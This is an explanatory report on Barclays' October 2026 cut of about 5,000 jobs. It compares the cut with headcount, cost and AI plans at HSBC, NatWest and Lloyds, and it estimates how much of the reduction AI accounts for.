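# Barclays' 2026 job cuts compared with AI and headcount plans at other UK banks

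## How large are the UK's big banks, and what counts as a job cut?

Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest, HSBC and Standard Chartered are the five big banks on the London stock market. Together they employ about half a million people, many outside the UK. On 22 October 2026 Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 full-time jobs by the end of the year, and it linked part of the cuts to artificial intelligence (AI). The other four have also made or announced reductions. The figures are hard to compare because the banks differ a lot in size and in where their staff work, and because "job cut" can refer to several different numbers.

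### Size and geography

Banks usually report staff as full-time equivalents (FTE), which count part-time staff as fractions of a full-time job. The HSBC and NatWest rows in the table use the banks' own FTE counts for 31 December 2025, from HSBC's *Interim Report* (2026) and NatWest Group's *2025 Annual Report and Accounts*. The other three totals are rougher because they come from Stock Analysis' *HSBC Holdings plc (LON:HSBA)*, a market-data page that lists employee numbers for comparable companies with no date, definition or split by country, so those rows have no UK share. The Barclays total is at least plausible, since the bank's chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, spoke of "over 90,000" colleagues on the *BCS Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

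| Bank | Total staff | Share in the UK | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 208,720 FTE | 15% | International banking, with large home businesses in Hong Kong and the UK |
| Barclays | about 93,000 | – | UK retail and corporate banking, a global investment bank, US credit cards |
| Standard Chartered | about 82,000 | – | Banking across Asia, Africa and the Middle East |
| Lloyds | about 60,000 | – | UK retail and commercial banking |
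| NatWest | 58,720 FTE | 64% | UK retail, private and business banking |

For the rows without a percentage, where a bank does business is a fair guide to where its staff are. Lloyds is mainly domestic; London Stock Exchange's *Lloyds Banking Group PLC (LLOY:LN)* (2026) describes it as a UK-based company focused on retail and commercial customers. Standard Chartered has its head office in London but does most of its business elsewhere, and its annual results list 21 markets in Asia and 11 in Africa (Standard Chartered, 2026). Barclays is between the two. Three of its five divisions are British, but its investment bank accounted for 55% of the group's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for how risky they are) at the end of 2025.

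The effect of a percentage cut on UK jobs depends on where a bank's staff work. If NatWest and HSBC each cut 5% of their staff, spread evenly across countries, NatWest would lose about 2,900 jobs, including about 1,900 in the UK, and HSBC would lose about 10,400, including about 1,600 in the UK. HSBC's cut would be three and a half times as large overall but would remove fewer British jobs. Real cuts are rarely spread that evenly. If all 10,400 of HSBC's cuts fell in the UK, it would lose almost a third of its British staff.

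A small change in a bank's total headcount can conceal larger changes in individual countries. NatWest's worldwide staff fell by 503 in 2025, less than 1%, but the UK lost 709 full-time-equivalent staff (FTE), Poland went from 804 to 77, and India gained 1,270.

Two of HSBC's four businesses are named after places, so figures for a business are easy to confuse with figures for the place. At the end of 2025, its "Hong Kong" business had 29,633 full-time-equivalent staff (FTE), while the territory had 25,639. The Standard's *HSBC cuts 4pc staff despite steady profit* (2025) reported that HSBC's Hong Kong headcount had fallen by more than 4% in six months, to 33,144, but that figure was for the business, and the territory had 26,082. HSBC's worldwide total fell by 174 over the same period.

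### Ways of counting a cut

Headcount is the number of people a bank employs, regardless of their hours. Two half-time cashiers count as two in headcount but one in full-time equivalent (FTE) terms. If one full-time cashier replaces them both, headcount falls by one and FTE stays the same.

Banks also differ in whom they count as staff. HSBC counts people with contracts of service whom it is paying on the reporting date, and it lists contractors separately (3,974 at the end of 2025). It can therefore lower its total by replacing an employee with a contractor who does the same work. NatWest includes temporary staff, so its total falls when it lets a temp go.

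A gross reduction counts the jobs a bank removes, while a net reduction subtracts the jobs the bank adds over the same period. Banks can cut jobs through attrition or redundancy. Attrition means not replacing people who leave. It costs little, but it is slow and gives the bank little control over who goes. Redundancy means dismissing people because the bank no longer needs their job done, or needs fewer people to do it, and it usually comes with a severance payment.

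An AI-linked cut is a job reduction that the employer attributes at least partly to AI, whether or not AI already does the work. That attribution may be wrong or premature.

Take an invented bank with 20,000 employees. Over a year it removes 1,000 jobs, creates 300 and sells a business whose 200 staff move to the buyer. To keep things simple, every job is full-time and has someone in it. The bank could truthfully report any of these totals:

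| What the bank reports | Calculation | Jobs | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross reduction | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Net reduction, leaving out the sale | 1,000 − 300 | 700 | 3.5% |
| Gross reduction plus the sale | 1,000 + 200 | 1,200 | 6% |
| Fall in total staff | 1,000 − 300 + 200 | 900 | 4.5% |

The 200 people in the business it sold still have jobs with a different employer, so the effect on employment is closer to 700 than to 900. If 600 of the 1,000 went through attrition, the bank could also say it had made just 400 people redundant. If all the lost jobs were in Britain and all the new ones in India, its UK staff would fall by 1,200 while the group total fell by 900.

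In August 2011, HSBC planned to cut 25,000 jobs by 2013, on top of 5,000 cuts it had already announced, according to *HSBC to axe 30,000 jobs despite pre-tax profits rise* from AZERTAC, the Azerbaijani state news agency. Together, the cuts equalled about 10% of its workforce. Its chief executive said the net number would be "a lot smaller" because HSBC would also be recruiting. The bank expected none of the 25,000 cuts to fall in the UK. These figures were all plans, so only a later staff count could establish how many jobs had gone.

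### From a cost target to fewer jobs

A round of job cuts often starts as a savings target, which managers then convert into a number of posts. Georges Elhedery, HSBC's chief executive, described this conversion to investors in May 2026 (*Asia seminar for investors and analysts group CEO introduction transcript*). The bank had promised to save $1.5 billion a year, about 8% of its payroll. It saved $600 million of that in 2025, which he equated to about 4,400 full-time employees.

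Those numbers imply a saving of roughly $136,000 per job. If $1.5 billion is 8% of payroll, the average HSBC employee costs about $89,000, so the jobs cut cost well above the average. That fits with Elhedery's statement that HSBC had removed 15% of its managing directors, about 300 people. Because these jobs cost more than average, cutting 8% of payroll removes rather less than 8% of jobs. The net fall in HSBC's total staff during 2025 was smaller still, at about 2,600 rather than 4,400, which is consistent with the bank hiring in some places while cutting in others.

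Banks pay for job cuts before they see the full savings. Suppose a post costs £60,000 a year and the bank pays £50,000 in severance to close it on 1 October. In that calendar year it spends £50,000 and saves £15,000. The year after, it saves the full £60,000. Banks therefore tend to quote "annualised" savings, which are what their actions will save over a full year once everyone has left.

HSBC's accounts show this delay between costs and savings. Its restructuring and related costs were $1.0 billion in 2025, according to WealthBriefingAsia (2026), and it saved $0.6 billion that year. By mid-2026 the bank put its annualised savings at $1.7 billion, for $1.4 billion of restructuring costs. Barclays uses the term "structural cost actions" for one-off spending, such as severance pay, that should lower its running costs. It told investors to expect £200 million to £300 million of this spending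 in 2025 and finished around the top of the range. Because the savings come later, any bank with a cost target for next year has a reason to pay for departures this year.

Investors mostly watch the cost-to-income ratio, which is operating costs divided by income. A lower ratio means the bank spends less to earn each pound. Barclays' ratio was 61% in 2025, on costs of £17.7 billion and income of £29.1 billion. The bank also reported £700 million of gross efficiency savings for the year, which are the costs it says it removed, before adding back inflation, investment and new spending. Its total costs rose by £1 billion, nearly half of it because the group had taken on Tesco Bank. The ratio still improved because income grew by 9%.

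HSBC's cost-to-income ratio also improved, from 49.9% to 46.2% in the first half of 2026, even though its operating expenses rose by 2%, according to MPA's *HSBC reports UK lending growth as first-half profit rises 23%* (2026). Revenue grew by 11%, partly because a $1.1 billion loss on HSBC's stake in a Chinese bank had reduced revenue a year earlier. Without that loss, the earlier ratio would have been about 48.3%, and the improvement a little over two points instead of nearly four. A better ratio is therefore weak evidence that a bank has cut staff, and it may have cut staff even if its total costs rose.

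### Branches and back offices before generative AI

UK banks were cutting branch and back-office work long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They closed branches as customers moved routine business to websites and phone apps. *Natwest to pump £50m into branches after shuttering a thousand* (Norman, 2026) reports that Lloyds had about 1,500 branches a decade ago and will have 610 once it completes the closures it announced in February 2026, a fall of almost 60%. Over the same decade Barclays closed more than 1,200 and NatWest more than 1,000. Some staff will have moved to other branches or to call centres, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change in employment than to its size. At NatWest, 81.8% of retail customers with active current accounts banked entirely digitally in 2025, which NatWest Group defines as using its app or website, and neither a branch nor the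 telephone, over 90 days. Banks may not have much more to save by closing branches. NatWest has promised that after nine more closures it will shut no branches until at least 2029, and Barclays now plans to expand its network.

Offshoring instead affected the support functions, which are technology, operations, finance, risk, compliance, human resources and other work that serves the rest of the business. When a bank moves this work to a cheaper country, the UK loses jobs even though people still do the work. At the end of June 2026 HSBC had about 17,500 more full-time-equivalent staff in India than in the UK. NatWest has nearly a third of its staff in India, though its customers are overwhelmingly British. Its accounts show fairly clearly that the Indian operation mainly serves the rest of the group. The operation had income of £584 million in 2025, and its region, which also includes small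 offices in Japan and Singapore, received £574 million in fees from other parts of the group. These recent figures don't show how much work banks moved before 2022 and how much they have moved since. Banks are still moving work. NatWest has recently shifted its private bank's engineering work from Switzerland to the UK and India, and opened a technology hub in Bengaluru.

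## What did Barclays announce in October 2026?

Barclays announced its job cuts on 22 October 2026 with its third-quarter results. The bank said in the results document that it was lowering costs through "expected technology-enabled FTE reductions" to make room for investment (quoted in IANS, *Barclays likely to cut about 5 pc of workforce in AI era*, 2026). Anna Cross, the finance director, put the reduction at about 5,000 full-time employees, or roughly 5% of staff. That is about 5.4% of the roughly 93,000 people Barclays employed at the end of 2025.

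### The count and the timetable

The 5,000 job cuts cover all of 2026, so they include about 1,000 that had already been made. *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* (Ingham, 2026) dates those to the first half of the year. Cross told reporters in October that 1,000 roles had gone and the rest would go by the end of the year, according to *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard.

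The 1,000 is probably a half-year count, and some of the other 4,000 people were probably already leaving by late October. If both accounts are exactly right, hardly anyone left between July and late October, and Barclays then had ten weeks to remove 4,000 jobs. Barclays spent £201 million on structural cost actions in the third quarter, about twice what it spent in the whole first half. Companies often record severance costs when they commit to a departure, which can be well before the person leaves.

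Barclays said in its speech to investors that the plan was also "subject to consultation", a condition that EconoTimes' *Barclays’ Cost Plan Targets 5,000 Jobs; Bloomberg Reports 200 Investment Bank Cuts* (2026) highlighted. UK employers have to consult staff representatives before making large numbers of people redundant, and those talks can change the total. Staff working out their notice stay on the payroll, so some of the 5,000 may still be in the bank's staff count for 31 December.

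In the remarks that reporters quoted, Barclays did not say whether the 5,000 figure was gross or net. It said in the speech that its structural cost actions would reduce full-time employees by that number, which, read literally, is a gross figure. Ingham said Barclays was reducing its headcount by about 5%, which sounds more like a net figure.

The difference matters this year because Barclays has been buying businesses. It completed its purchase of Best Egg, a US consumer lender, in the second quarter and expected to complete its purchase of GoHenry, which offers payment cards for children, in the fourth. If the 5,000 figure is net of all additions to staff, Barclays should end 2026 with about 88,000 staff. If it is gross, the total will probably be higher, even if Barclays makes all the cuts it promised.

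### Where the jobs are

Cross said that "around 60% of the group actions relate to support functions", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Barclays to Cut About 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Productivity Gains* (2026). She said this included fewer developers, because AI was making staff more productive.

Reuters took the 60% as a share of the job cuts, which would mean about 3,000 jobs in support functions. EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) points out that Cross was describing the bank's "actions" and did not give a share of the jobs. She may have meant 60% of the money, in which case the number of jobs depends on what each one costs to close. If closing a support post cost 50% more than closing any other, 60% of the money would cover only half of the jobs, or 2,500. So 3,000 is a fair estimate, but it isn't a Barclays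 figure. The number of developers among those jobs is unknown.

The other 40% presumably falls in the businesses that deal with customers and markets. Barclays UK, the retail bank, will bear some of it, even though its income had grown by 7% over the year to the second quarter while its costs stayed flat. In July Cross told investors that the coming cost actions might raise the division's costs in the second half of 2026 but would help lower them in 2027 and 2028. Most of the retail bank's cuts will probably fall outside its branches, because the branch network is due to expand.

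The 5,000 is a worldwide total, and neither EconoTimes nor Reuters gave a split by country, so it is unclear from the announcement alone how many British jobs will go.

### What the cuts cost and save

Barclays described the cuts as a way to lower costs, but it expects total costs to rise this year and fall only slightly next year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | £17.7bn | about £18.5bn (forecast) | about £18.4bn (forecast) |
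| Structural cost actions | about £300m | about £600m (including plans for the fourth quarter) | – |
| Gross efficiency savings | about £700m | £350m in the first half | over £1.1bn (forecast) |

The £600 million for 2026 consists of about £100 million in the first half, £201 million in the third quarter and about £300 million that Barclays planned for the fourth. Barclays spent half as much in 2025, and the £300 million increase accounts for more than a third of the rise in total costs between the two years.

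Barclays expects gross efficiency savings of more than £1.1 billion in 2027, but its costs should fall by only about £100 million, so it must be planning to add about £1 billion of other costs through inflation, pay, investment and growth. The real figure is probably higher. If one-off spending went back to £300 million in 2027, that alone would reduce total costs by £300 million, and the added costs would have to be about £1.3 billion. The job cuts mainly pay for other things, as the bank's phrase "creating capacity for further investment" suggests.

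The cuts will not produce all of the £1.1 billion either. On the July results call, Barclays (2026) told investors to expect each pound spent on its cost actions to save about a pound within 12 months. The £500 million of spending in the second half of 2026 should therefore save about £500 million, a little under half of the 2027 figure. Most of the rest would have to come from the kind of efficiency work that saved £700 million in 2025, and that work may well include job cuts too.

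£600 million spread over 5,000 jobs is £120,000 a job, but this is only a rough guide to what people will receive. The average payment would be smaller if some of the money goes on things other than severance. It could be larger if many of the jobs go through attrition and Barclays makes fewer people redundant.

### From the February targets to the October figure

The cuts grew out of a cost plan from February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Barclays aimed to save £2 billion, having cut 5,000 jobs in 2023. The deadline was the end of 2026. By October 2025 the bank had saved £1.5 billion (Barclays, 2025).

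In February 2026, with a year of that plan still to run, the bank set new targets to 2028. The main one was for return on tangible equity, which is profit as a percentage of shareholders' money in the bank, leaving out intangible assets such as goodwill. Barclays was aiming for more than 12% in 2026 and more than 14% in 2028. A bank can raise this ratio by earning more, spending less or using less capital, so the target did not by itself commit Barclays to job cuts.

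Executives were still playing down the effect of AI on jobs in the spring. In April Vim Maru, the chief executive of Barclays UK, told Business Matters, the magazine that published Ingham's report, that the bank was using AI to streamline internal processes. He was cautious about what this meant for staff and compared it with the arrival of cash machines, when he said banks had moved people to other work rather than making them redundant. That month, Barclays and seven other firms also began testing AI applications in a scheme run and supervised by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator. The tests were due to finish by the end of 2026, so at least some of the bank's AI was still on trial while it was cutting jobs.

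Barclays gave the first clear notice of a bigger round of cuts with its half-year results in July, when it reported that second-quarter profit before tax had risen more than 30% to £3.3 billion. Venkatakrishnan said the bank would use some of the money from the strong first half to take "further cost actions later in 2026", after first increasing payouts to shareholders. Cross said these actions would cost up to £500 million in the second half, well above what Barclays had spent on such actions in the whole of either 2024 or 2025.

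By then Barclays had nearly met its old target of £2 billion in savings. It had saved £1.5 billion by October 2025 and another £350 million in the first half of 2026, a total of £1.85 billion even without the last quarter of 2025. It hardly needed another £500 million of cost actions to reach £2 billion. Venkatakrishnan said these actions would give the bank "greater cost flexibility" from 2027 and made him more confident about the 2028 target.

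Investors already knew from the range Cross gave in July roughly how much Barclays would spend. In October they learned how many jobs the bank would cut, and that it planned to spend the top of that range: £201 million for the third quarter and £300 million for the fourth, or £501 million in total.

### The third-quarter results

Barclays made a pre-tax profit of £2.322 billion in the three months to the end of September, 12% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected about £2.4 billion. The shortfall came largely from trading in bonds, currencies and commodities, where income fell 19% to £1.012 billion; analysts had forecast almost £1.3 billion. "I am disappointed," Venkatakrishnan said of that business. Income from share trading rose 47% to £1.010 billion, and the group's total income rose 3% to £7.4 billion.

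Barclays had announced the spending on cost actions in July, after a very good quarter, so the timing doesn't suggest that the job cuts were a response to a poor one. The spending reduced the profit reported in October. Barclays had spent £93 million on cost actions in the same quarter a year earlier, and without this spending in either year, profit would have risen by about 16% instead of 12%.

Barclays was also not short of money. On the same day, it announced a £500 million share buyback, which returns cash to shareholders by buying the bank's own shares, on top of the £1 billion buyback announced in July. Its cost-to-income ratio improved from 63% to 62%. Barclays is targeting a ratio in the high 50s for the full year, and its forecasts are consistent with that, since costs of £18.5 billion on the £31.5 billion of income it predicted in July would give about 59%.

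Return on tangible equity was 11.7% in the quarter and 13.8% over the first nine months, so the bank was still on course for more than 12% in 2026. Venkatakrishnan said Barclays had met or was on track to meet all its group targets for the year, and he reaffirmed its 2028 targets.

The announcement also came six days before John Healey's first Budget as chancellor, in which banks expected a tax rise. Ingham recalls that Venkatakrishnan warned in September 2025 that higher taxes on banks would mean fewer jobs. There is little sign that the Budget prompted these cuts, since Barclays had set aside the money for them three months earlier.

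### News since 22 October

Most later reports concern the investment bank. In mid-November Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Barclays might cut about 200 jobs there, mainly in New York and London and at several levels of seniority. The cuts could start as soon as 17 November. A Barclays spokesperson declined to comment, and the bank has not confirmed the number, locations or timing. According to EconoTimes, the trade site eFinancialCareers reported that some investment bankers in New York had lost their jobs on 12 November and that more cuts would follow in London the next week.

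Bloomberg described the 200 roles as additional to the 5,000. If that is right, the 5,000 does not include every job Barclays is cutting this year, which would make it harder to treat that figure as the net change in staff. The investment bank's costs rose by 4% in the third quarter, while its income rose by 1%. Barclays has not linked those figures to the reported cuts.

The bank has said it will go into more detail about its costs when it publishes its full-year results in February 2027.

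## How much of Barclays' reduction is due to AI?

AI probably accounts for a minority of the 5,000 job cuts. Barclays executives tied AI to only one group of jobs, software developers, and described it as an addition to a larger technology programme. The bank has not said how many cuts it attributes to AI, so any number is an estimate.

### What the executives said

Anna Cross made the clearest link between AI and the job cuts on the results call. *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (Mawson, 2026) quotes her as saying that the actions in support functions included "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". Cross also said that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% over the past year, and that changes to branch staffing had cut the number of employees per branch by about 10%. She didn't credit AI with either change in the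 remarks that reporters quoted.

C.S. Venkatakrishnan said on the same call that Barclays would use AI "at scale", but that AI was "the icing on the cake, not the cake". By the cake he meant standardised data, modern infrastructure and simpler processes, all of which can remove jobs without any AI. For example, if two parts of a bank keep customers' addresses in separate systems, staff have to find and correct mismatches. Most of that work disappears if the bank moves to a single customer record.

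Reporters disagree about how much credit Venkatakrishnan gave AI. In *Barclays and Natwest signal start of banking’s AI job squeeze*, Norman (2026) reports that he said AI was driving the "bulk of efficiency gains". In *Indian American banker CS Venkatakrishnan leads Barclays’ AI push*, Chowdhury (2026) reports that he attributed the gains to several years of investment in technology.

Chowdhury's version is probably right. Both reporters also quote Venkatakrishnan as saying that AI has "an important role to play" and may have a more important one in future. If AI had already produced most of the gains, that would be an odd way to describe it and hard to reconcile with the remark about icing. Norman quotes only the words "bulk of efficiency gains" and paraphrases the claim that AI was driving them, so Venkatakrishnan may well have been talking about technology in general.

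The bank's written announcement also described the cuts more broadly than many headlines did, as "technology-enabled", which could cover anything from an AI coding assistant to a better phone app. The News International's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as AI reshapes banking* (2026) attributes the cuts to organisational streamlining and AI-driven efficiencies but does not give the number of jobs cut for each.

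The timing is another reason to doubt that AI was the main cause. Norman recalls that in May 2026 Venkatakrishnan said the "fundamental impact" of AI was coming but that he didn't quite see it "yet". About 1,000 of the 5,000 jobs went in the first half of the year, so AI is unlikely to explain many of those. Two months later, in July, Barclays told investors it would spend up to £500 million on cost actions in the second half. Either the bank's view of AI changed very quickly or most of the plan did not depend on it. However, he may have meant something much bigger by a "fundamental impact" than needing fewer developers.

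### From saved time to a closed post

In the remarks reporters quoted, Barclays' executives did not name the AI tools that its developers and call centres use or say how much time those tools save. Chowdhury quotes Venkatakrishnan as saying of AI, "Where the infrastructure is modern, we've been applying it here." Parts of the bank with older systems have presumably gained less.

Saving time on a task does not automatically remove a job. Suppose a hypothetical bank has 100 developers who each work 40 hours a week. They spend 16 of those hours writing code and the rest on design, testing, meetings and fixing faults. If an AI tool cuts their coding time by a quarter, each developer saves four hours a week. Together they save 400 hours, which equals the weekly hours of ten developers.

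At this point the bank has not saved any money, because it still employs all 100 developers, each with four spare hours a week. To save money, managers have to share out the work among 90 people and close ten posts. If each developer needs two of the spare hours to check AI-written code, the bank can close only five. The managers could also keep all 100 and ask them to build more software, which would be reasonable for a bank that is still replacing old systems.

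AI can therefore make a job cut possible without making it necessary. Barclays chose to use at least some of the extra productivity to employ fewer developers while it was trying to lower its costs.

Less work leads to fewer jobs more directly in a call centre, because the work arrives as calls. Suppose 1,000 people each answer 50 calls a day, or 50,000 in total. If the number of calls falls by 10%, as it did at Barclays, 900 people can answer the remaining 45,000. Cross said that technology had also made call-centre staff more productive. If each person in the example could answer 5% more calls, about 857 people would be enough. The bank could close many of the surplus posts by not replacing people who leave.

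How much of the reduction is due to AI depends on why customers stopped calling. A chatbot that answers their questions uses AI, but a new app button for freezing a lost card might prevent just as many calls without it.

A bank can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. The job-cut tracker Layoffs.fyi counts such cuts as AI-related, along with jobs that AI has replaced, according to Mawson. Barclays said it was cutting costs to make room for investment. If some of that investment goes into AI, some of the 5,000 jobs could count as AI-related under this wider definition, even if people or older software take over the work.

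### A rough range for AI's share

A sensible definition of AI's share is the number of the 5,000 jobs that Barclays would have kept this year if it had no AI but had done everything else the same. Barclays has published nothing that gives this number directly, but Cross's remarks allow a rough estimate.

About 3,000 of the cuts are in support functions, if Cross's 60% applies to jobs as well as to "actions". Only some of these are developers. If the share is between a third and a half, that would be 1,000 to 1,500 jobs, or 20% to 30% of the total, but these fractions are assumptions. AI would not explain every developer job lost, since banks also let developers go when projects end or when they move work to cheaper countries. However, AI may have removed some jobs in call centres and operations that Cross did not mention.

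AI would have to account for more than 2,500 jobs to explain most of the cuts. If it played no part in the 1,000 that went in the first half, it would have to explain more than 62% of the other 4,000. That would mean nearly all the support jobs, or many customer-service jobs as well. This is possible, but it doesn't fit well with Venkatakrishnan's description of AI as icing.

It is also hard to split the credit between AI and modernisation, because AI works better on modern systems. Suppose that in one department modern systems alone would remove six jobs, AI alone would remove one, and the two together remove ten. AI seems to have removed four jobs if the bank modernises first, but only one if it adds AI first. Both counts are correct, so AI's share of the cuts can be put at either 40% or 10%. Barclays has mostly modernised first, so managers who look at the latest round of cuts may see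 more of AI's effect than of the years of work that made it possible.

### The savings per job

Barclays expects more than £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings in 2027. Spread over 5,000 jobs, that would be more than £220,000 a job, which is too much for the job cuts to be the only source.

Barclays' total costs in 2025 were £17.7 billion, or about £190,000 for each of its roughly 93,000 employees. That includes buildings, computers, marketing and all other costs, so the average employee must cost much less than that. The cuts could save the whole £1.1 billion only if the people leaving cost much more than average. Some investment bankers do, but most of the cuts seem to be in support functions.

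HSBC's figures give a rough idea of what a bank job costs. They imply that its average employee costs about $89,000 a year (£66,000 at $1.34 to the pound), and that the jobs it removed in 2025 cost about $136,000 (£100,000) each. Barclays' guidance implies a slightly higher figure of £120,000 a job, because it expects to save about a pound for each pound spent, so its £600 million of cost actions in 2026 should save about £600 million.

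| Assumed yearly saving per job | Where the assumption comes from | Saving from 5,000 jobs | Share of £1.1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| £66,000 | HSBC's average employee | £330m | 30% |
| £100,000 | The jobs HSBC removed in 2025 | £500m | 45% |
| £120,000 | Barclays' guidance on its cost actions | £600m | 55% |
| £190,000 | All of Barclays' costs, divided by its staff | £950m | 86% |

The bottom row shows the most that cutting average-cost jobs could save, because closing a post does not remove its share of every other cost. The £120,000 row may also be too high, because some of the cost actions could be spending on things other than staff, which would bring its own savings. HSBC is an imperfect guide to Barclays because its cuts included about 300 managing directors and it employs many people in India.

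Every row assumes that all 5,000 jobs are full-time, that they are gone by the end of December, that Barclays does not refill them, and that a full year of savings from each counts towards the 2027 figure. The last assumption overstates the savings if the £1.1 billion means new savings compared with 2026. If the first 1,000 people left at an even pace between January and June, their jobs would already have saved an average of nine months of costs in 2026 and would add only three more months in 2027, the equivalent of 250 full-year jobs. The 5,000 cuts would then count as 4,250 full-year jobs, which at £100,000 each would save £425 million, or 39% of the £1.1 billion.

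The job cuts supply an estimated 40% to 55% of the savings, and AI's share would be smaller. If AI accounted for 1,000 of the job cuts and each job cost £100,000, those cuts would save £100 million, or about 9% of total savings. AI could also save money without removing employees, for example by letting the bank use fewer outside contractors, but Barclays has not published a figure for that.

Much of the £1.1 billion in gross savings for 2027 continues what Barclays was already doing. The bank had saved about £700 million a year over the previous two years, according to EconoTimes, so the 2027 figure is about £400 million higher. If each pound spent on cost actions saves a pound, this year's £300 million increase in that spending would produce £300 million of the extra savings. The increase explains how Barclays is paying for a larger round of cuts, but not why it thinks it can manage without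 the staff, and AI could be part of that reason.

### The 2023 job cuts

Fortune reported that Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023. ChatGPT was still new then, and banks had had little time to build generative AI into their work, so it can hardly have been the main reason for those cuts. Barclays therefore did not need generative AI to make a cut of this size.

The savings that followed support the same conclusion. By the end of 2025, Barclays had saved £1.7 billion of the £2 billion it had promised by the end of 2026. It saved another £350 million in the first half of 2026, passing the target about six months early. Most of these savings came before Venkatakrishnan said in May that he did not yet see a fundamental impact from AI.

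This is a limited test, because two cuts of the same size can have different causes. A bank usually starts with the jobs it can most easily do without, so a second 5,000 may be harder to cut, and AI may have helped Barclays do it. Barclays also took over Tesco Bank between the two rounds. A takeover often leaves two teams doing similar work, which would be a reason for job cuts in 2026 unrelated to AI.

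If Barclays could cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 without much help from AI, it could probably have cut a good number in 2026 without it too. The comparison is weaker evidence that AI made no difference to the 2026 cuts, and nobody outside the bank can calculate how many fewer jobs Barclays would have cut without it.

### Unite's criticism

DIGIT's *Barclays to Cut 5,000 Jobs Amid AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Sharon Graham, general secretary of the trade union Unite, accused the bank of treating AI as "an excuse" to get rid of loyal staff. Unite argues that employers should retrain people before eliminating roles.

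Chowdhury reports that a spokesperson said Barclays will keep helping its staff learn new skills and advance their careers as customers' needs change. This responds to the point about retraining only in general terms, without a figure for how many of the people in the 5,000 jobs the bank has retrained or moved to other work. It also doesn't address whether AI was the real reason for the cuts.

Unite is right that Barclays had other reasons to cut. The bank had cost targets for 2027 and 2028, it had announced the money for the cuts in July, and it had made a cut of the same size before generative AI could have had much effect. But "excuse" implies that Barclays blamed AI for the cuts, and it mostly didn't. A chief executive who wanted an excuse would be more likely to exaggerate AI's role than to call it icing. The main exception is Cross's comment about developers, which is specific and could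 be true.

Unite's argument for retraining also does not depend on whether AI is an "excuse". Even if AI has made some developers unnecessary, Barclays could have offered them other work, and the union would have a reason to object if it had not.

Better evidence could settle much of the factual disagreement:

| Evidence | If AI made the jobs unnecessary | If AI is mainly an excuse |
|---|---|---|
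| Where the cuts fall | Mostly in teams that already use AI heavily | Little connection with the use of AI |
| Work done after the cuts | Software output and service hold up | Delays, faults or complaints increase |
| Contractors and outside suppliers | Spending stays flat or falls | Spending rises as others take over the work |
| Hiring over the next two years | Few similar jobs return | Barclays refills the jobs, perhaps in cheaper countries |

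None of these would be conclusive alone. For example, service could hold up because a team was already overstaffed, and complaints could rise for a while even if the AI worked well. Knowing where the jobs are would also help, but DIGIT notes that the effect on places such as Barclays' large Glasgow campus is still unclear.

The most useful comparison would be between Barclays teams that have AI and those that don't. Venkatakrishnan said the bank applies AI where its infrastructure is modern, so there should be similar teams that differ mainly in whether they have it. If developer numbers fell by 15% in teams with AI and by 5% in teams without it, AI would plausibly explain about 10 of the 15 percentage points, provided the modern systems had not themselves reduced the need for developers. Barclays should already have the staff records to make this comparison. Barclays may also disclose some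 of its reasoning for the cuts during consultations, because UK law requires employers to give staff representatives their reasons in writing.

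## What have Lloyds and NatWest done and planned?

Lloyds and NatWest do most of their business in Britain, so their staffing decisions affect UK jobs more directly than Barclays' worldwide cut of 5,000 jobs. In July 2026 Lloyds announced a plan to save about £2 billion by 2030, partly with AI, but it did not say how many jobs it would cut. NatWest had about 1,400 fewer full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) at the end of September than at the start of the year, partly because it sold a business and some staff moved to a new employer.

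### Lloyds' plan to 2030

Charlie Nunn, Lloyds' chief executive, presented the plan, Accelerate 2030, on 30 July 2026. It follows a five-year strategy that ends this year. Lloyds aims for £2 billion of gross cost savings between 2027 and 2030, according to S&P Global (2026). It also wants its cost-to-income ratio to fall every year, from just under 50% in 2026 to below 45% in 2030, according to Lloyds Banking Group's *2026 half year results* (2026).

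Lloyds could meet both targets while spending more than it does now. It expects operating costs of just under £9.9 billion in 2026, which implies income of about £19.8 billion at a cost-to-income ratio of 50%. It also expects income to grow at a mid-single-digit rate each year. If that means 5%, income would reach about £24.1 billion in 2030, and costs could rise to £10.8 billion, about £900 million more than in 2026, with the ratio still at 45%. The plan therefore doesn't require Lloyds to shrink its total workforce, though it would have to remove a lot of existing costs to make room for new ones.

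Under its old strategy, Lloyds made more than £2 billion of gross savings between 2022 and the middle of this year. But its operating costs in the first half were £4.9 billion, the same as a year earlier, because inflation, growth and the purchase of the rest of Schroders Personal Wealth, a financial advice business, offset the savings from the past year.

Lloyds also said that lower severance costs helped keep its spending flat, so it was probably paying fewer people to leave in early 2026 than a year earlier, or paying them less. Barclays' severance costs, by contrast, were about to rise. Lloyds was not short of money, since its pre-tax profit for the half-year rose 23% to £4.3 billion and it announced another £1 billion share buyback.

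### How much of the £2 billion comes from AI?

Lloyds has not put a figure on AI's part in the savings. *‘It’s going to impact work’* (Norman, 2026) describes Lloyds in its headline as cutting £2 billion "with AI". In *Lloyds reports first-half profit up 23%, outlines AI-driven cost-cutting plans*, White (2026) reports for Reuters that Nunn said the bank would use "technology such as AI" to save about £2 billion, but declined to give details. That wording is a little looser, since it could include a good deal of ordinary software.

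Nunn also said that the bank would keep using the methods behind the previous £2 billion. WealthBriefing quotes the bank's list: better productivity, newer technology, more digital dealings with customers and less office space, which saves money whether or not staff use AI.

Lloyds' old plan gives a rough estimate of how much AI needs to contribute to the new one. Savings of £2 billion over the five years from 2022 to 2026 come to £400 million a year. The new plan needs £500 million a year for four years, or £2 billion in total. If the older methods kept saving £400 million a year, they would save £1.6 billion, and the other £400 million, or 20% of the total, would have to come from AI. But Lloyds passed £2 billion after only four and a half years, so the old rate was closer to £440 million a year. At that rate, about £220 million, or 11%, would have to come from AI.

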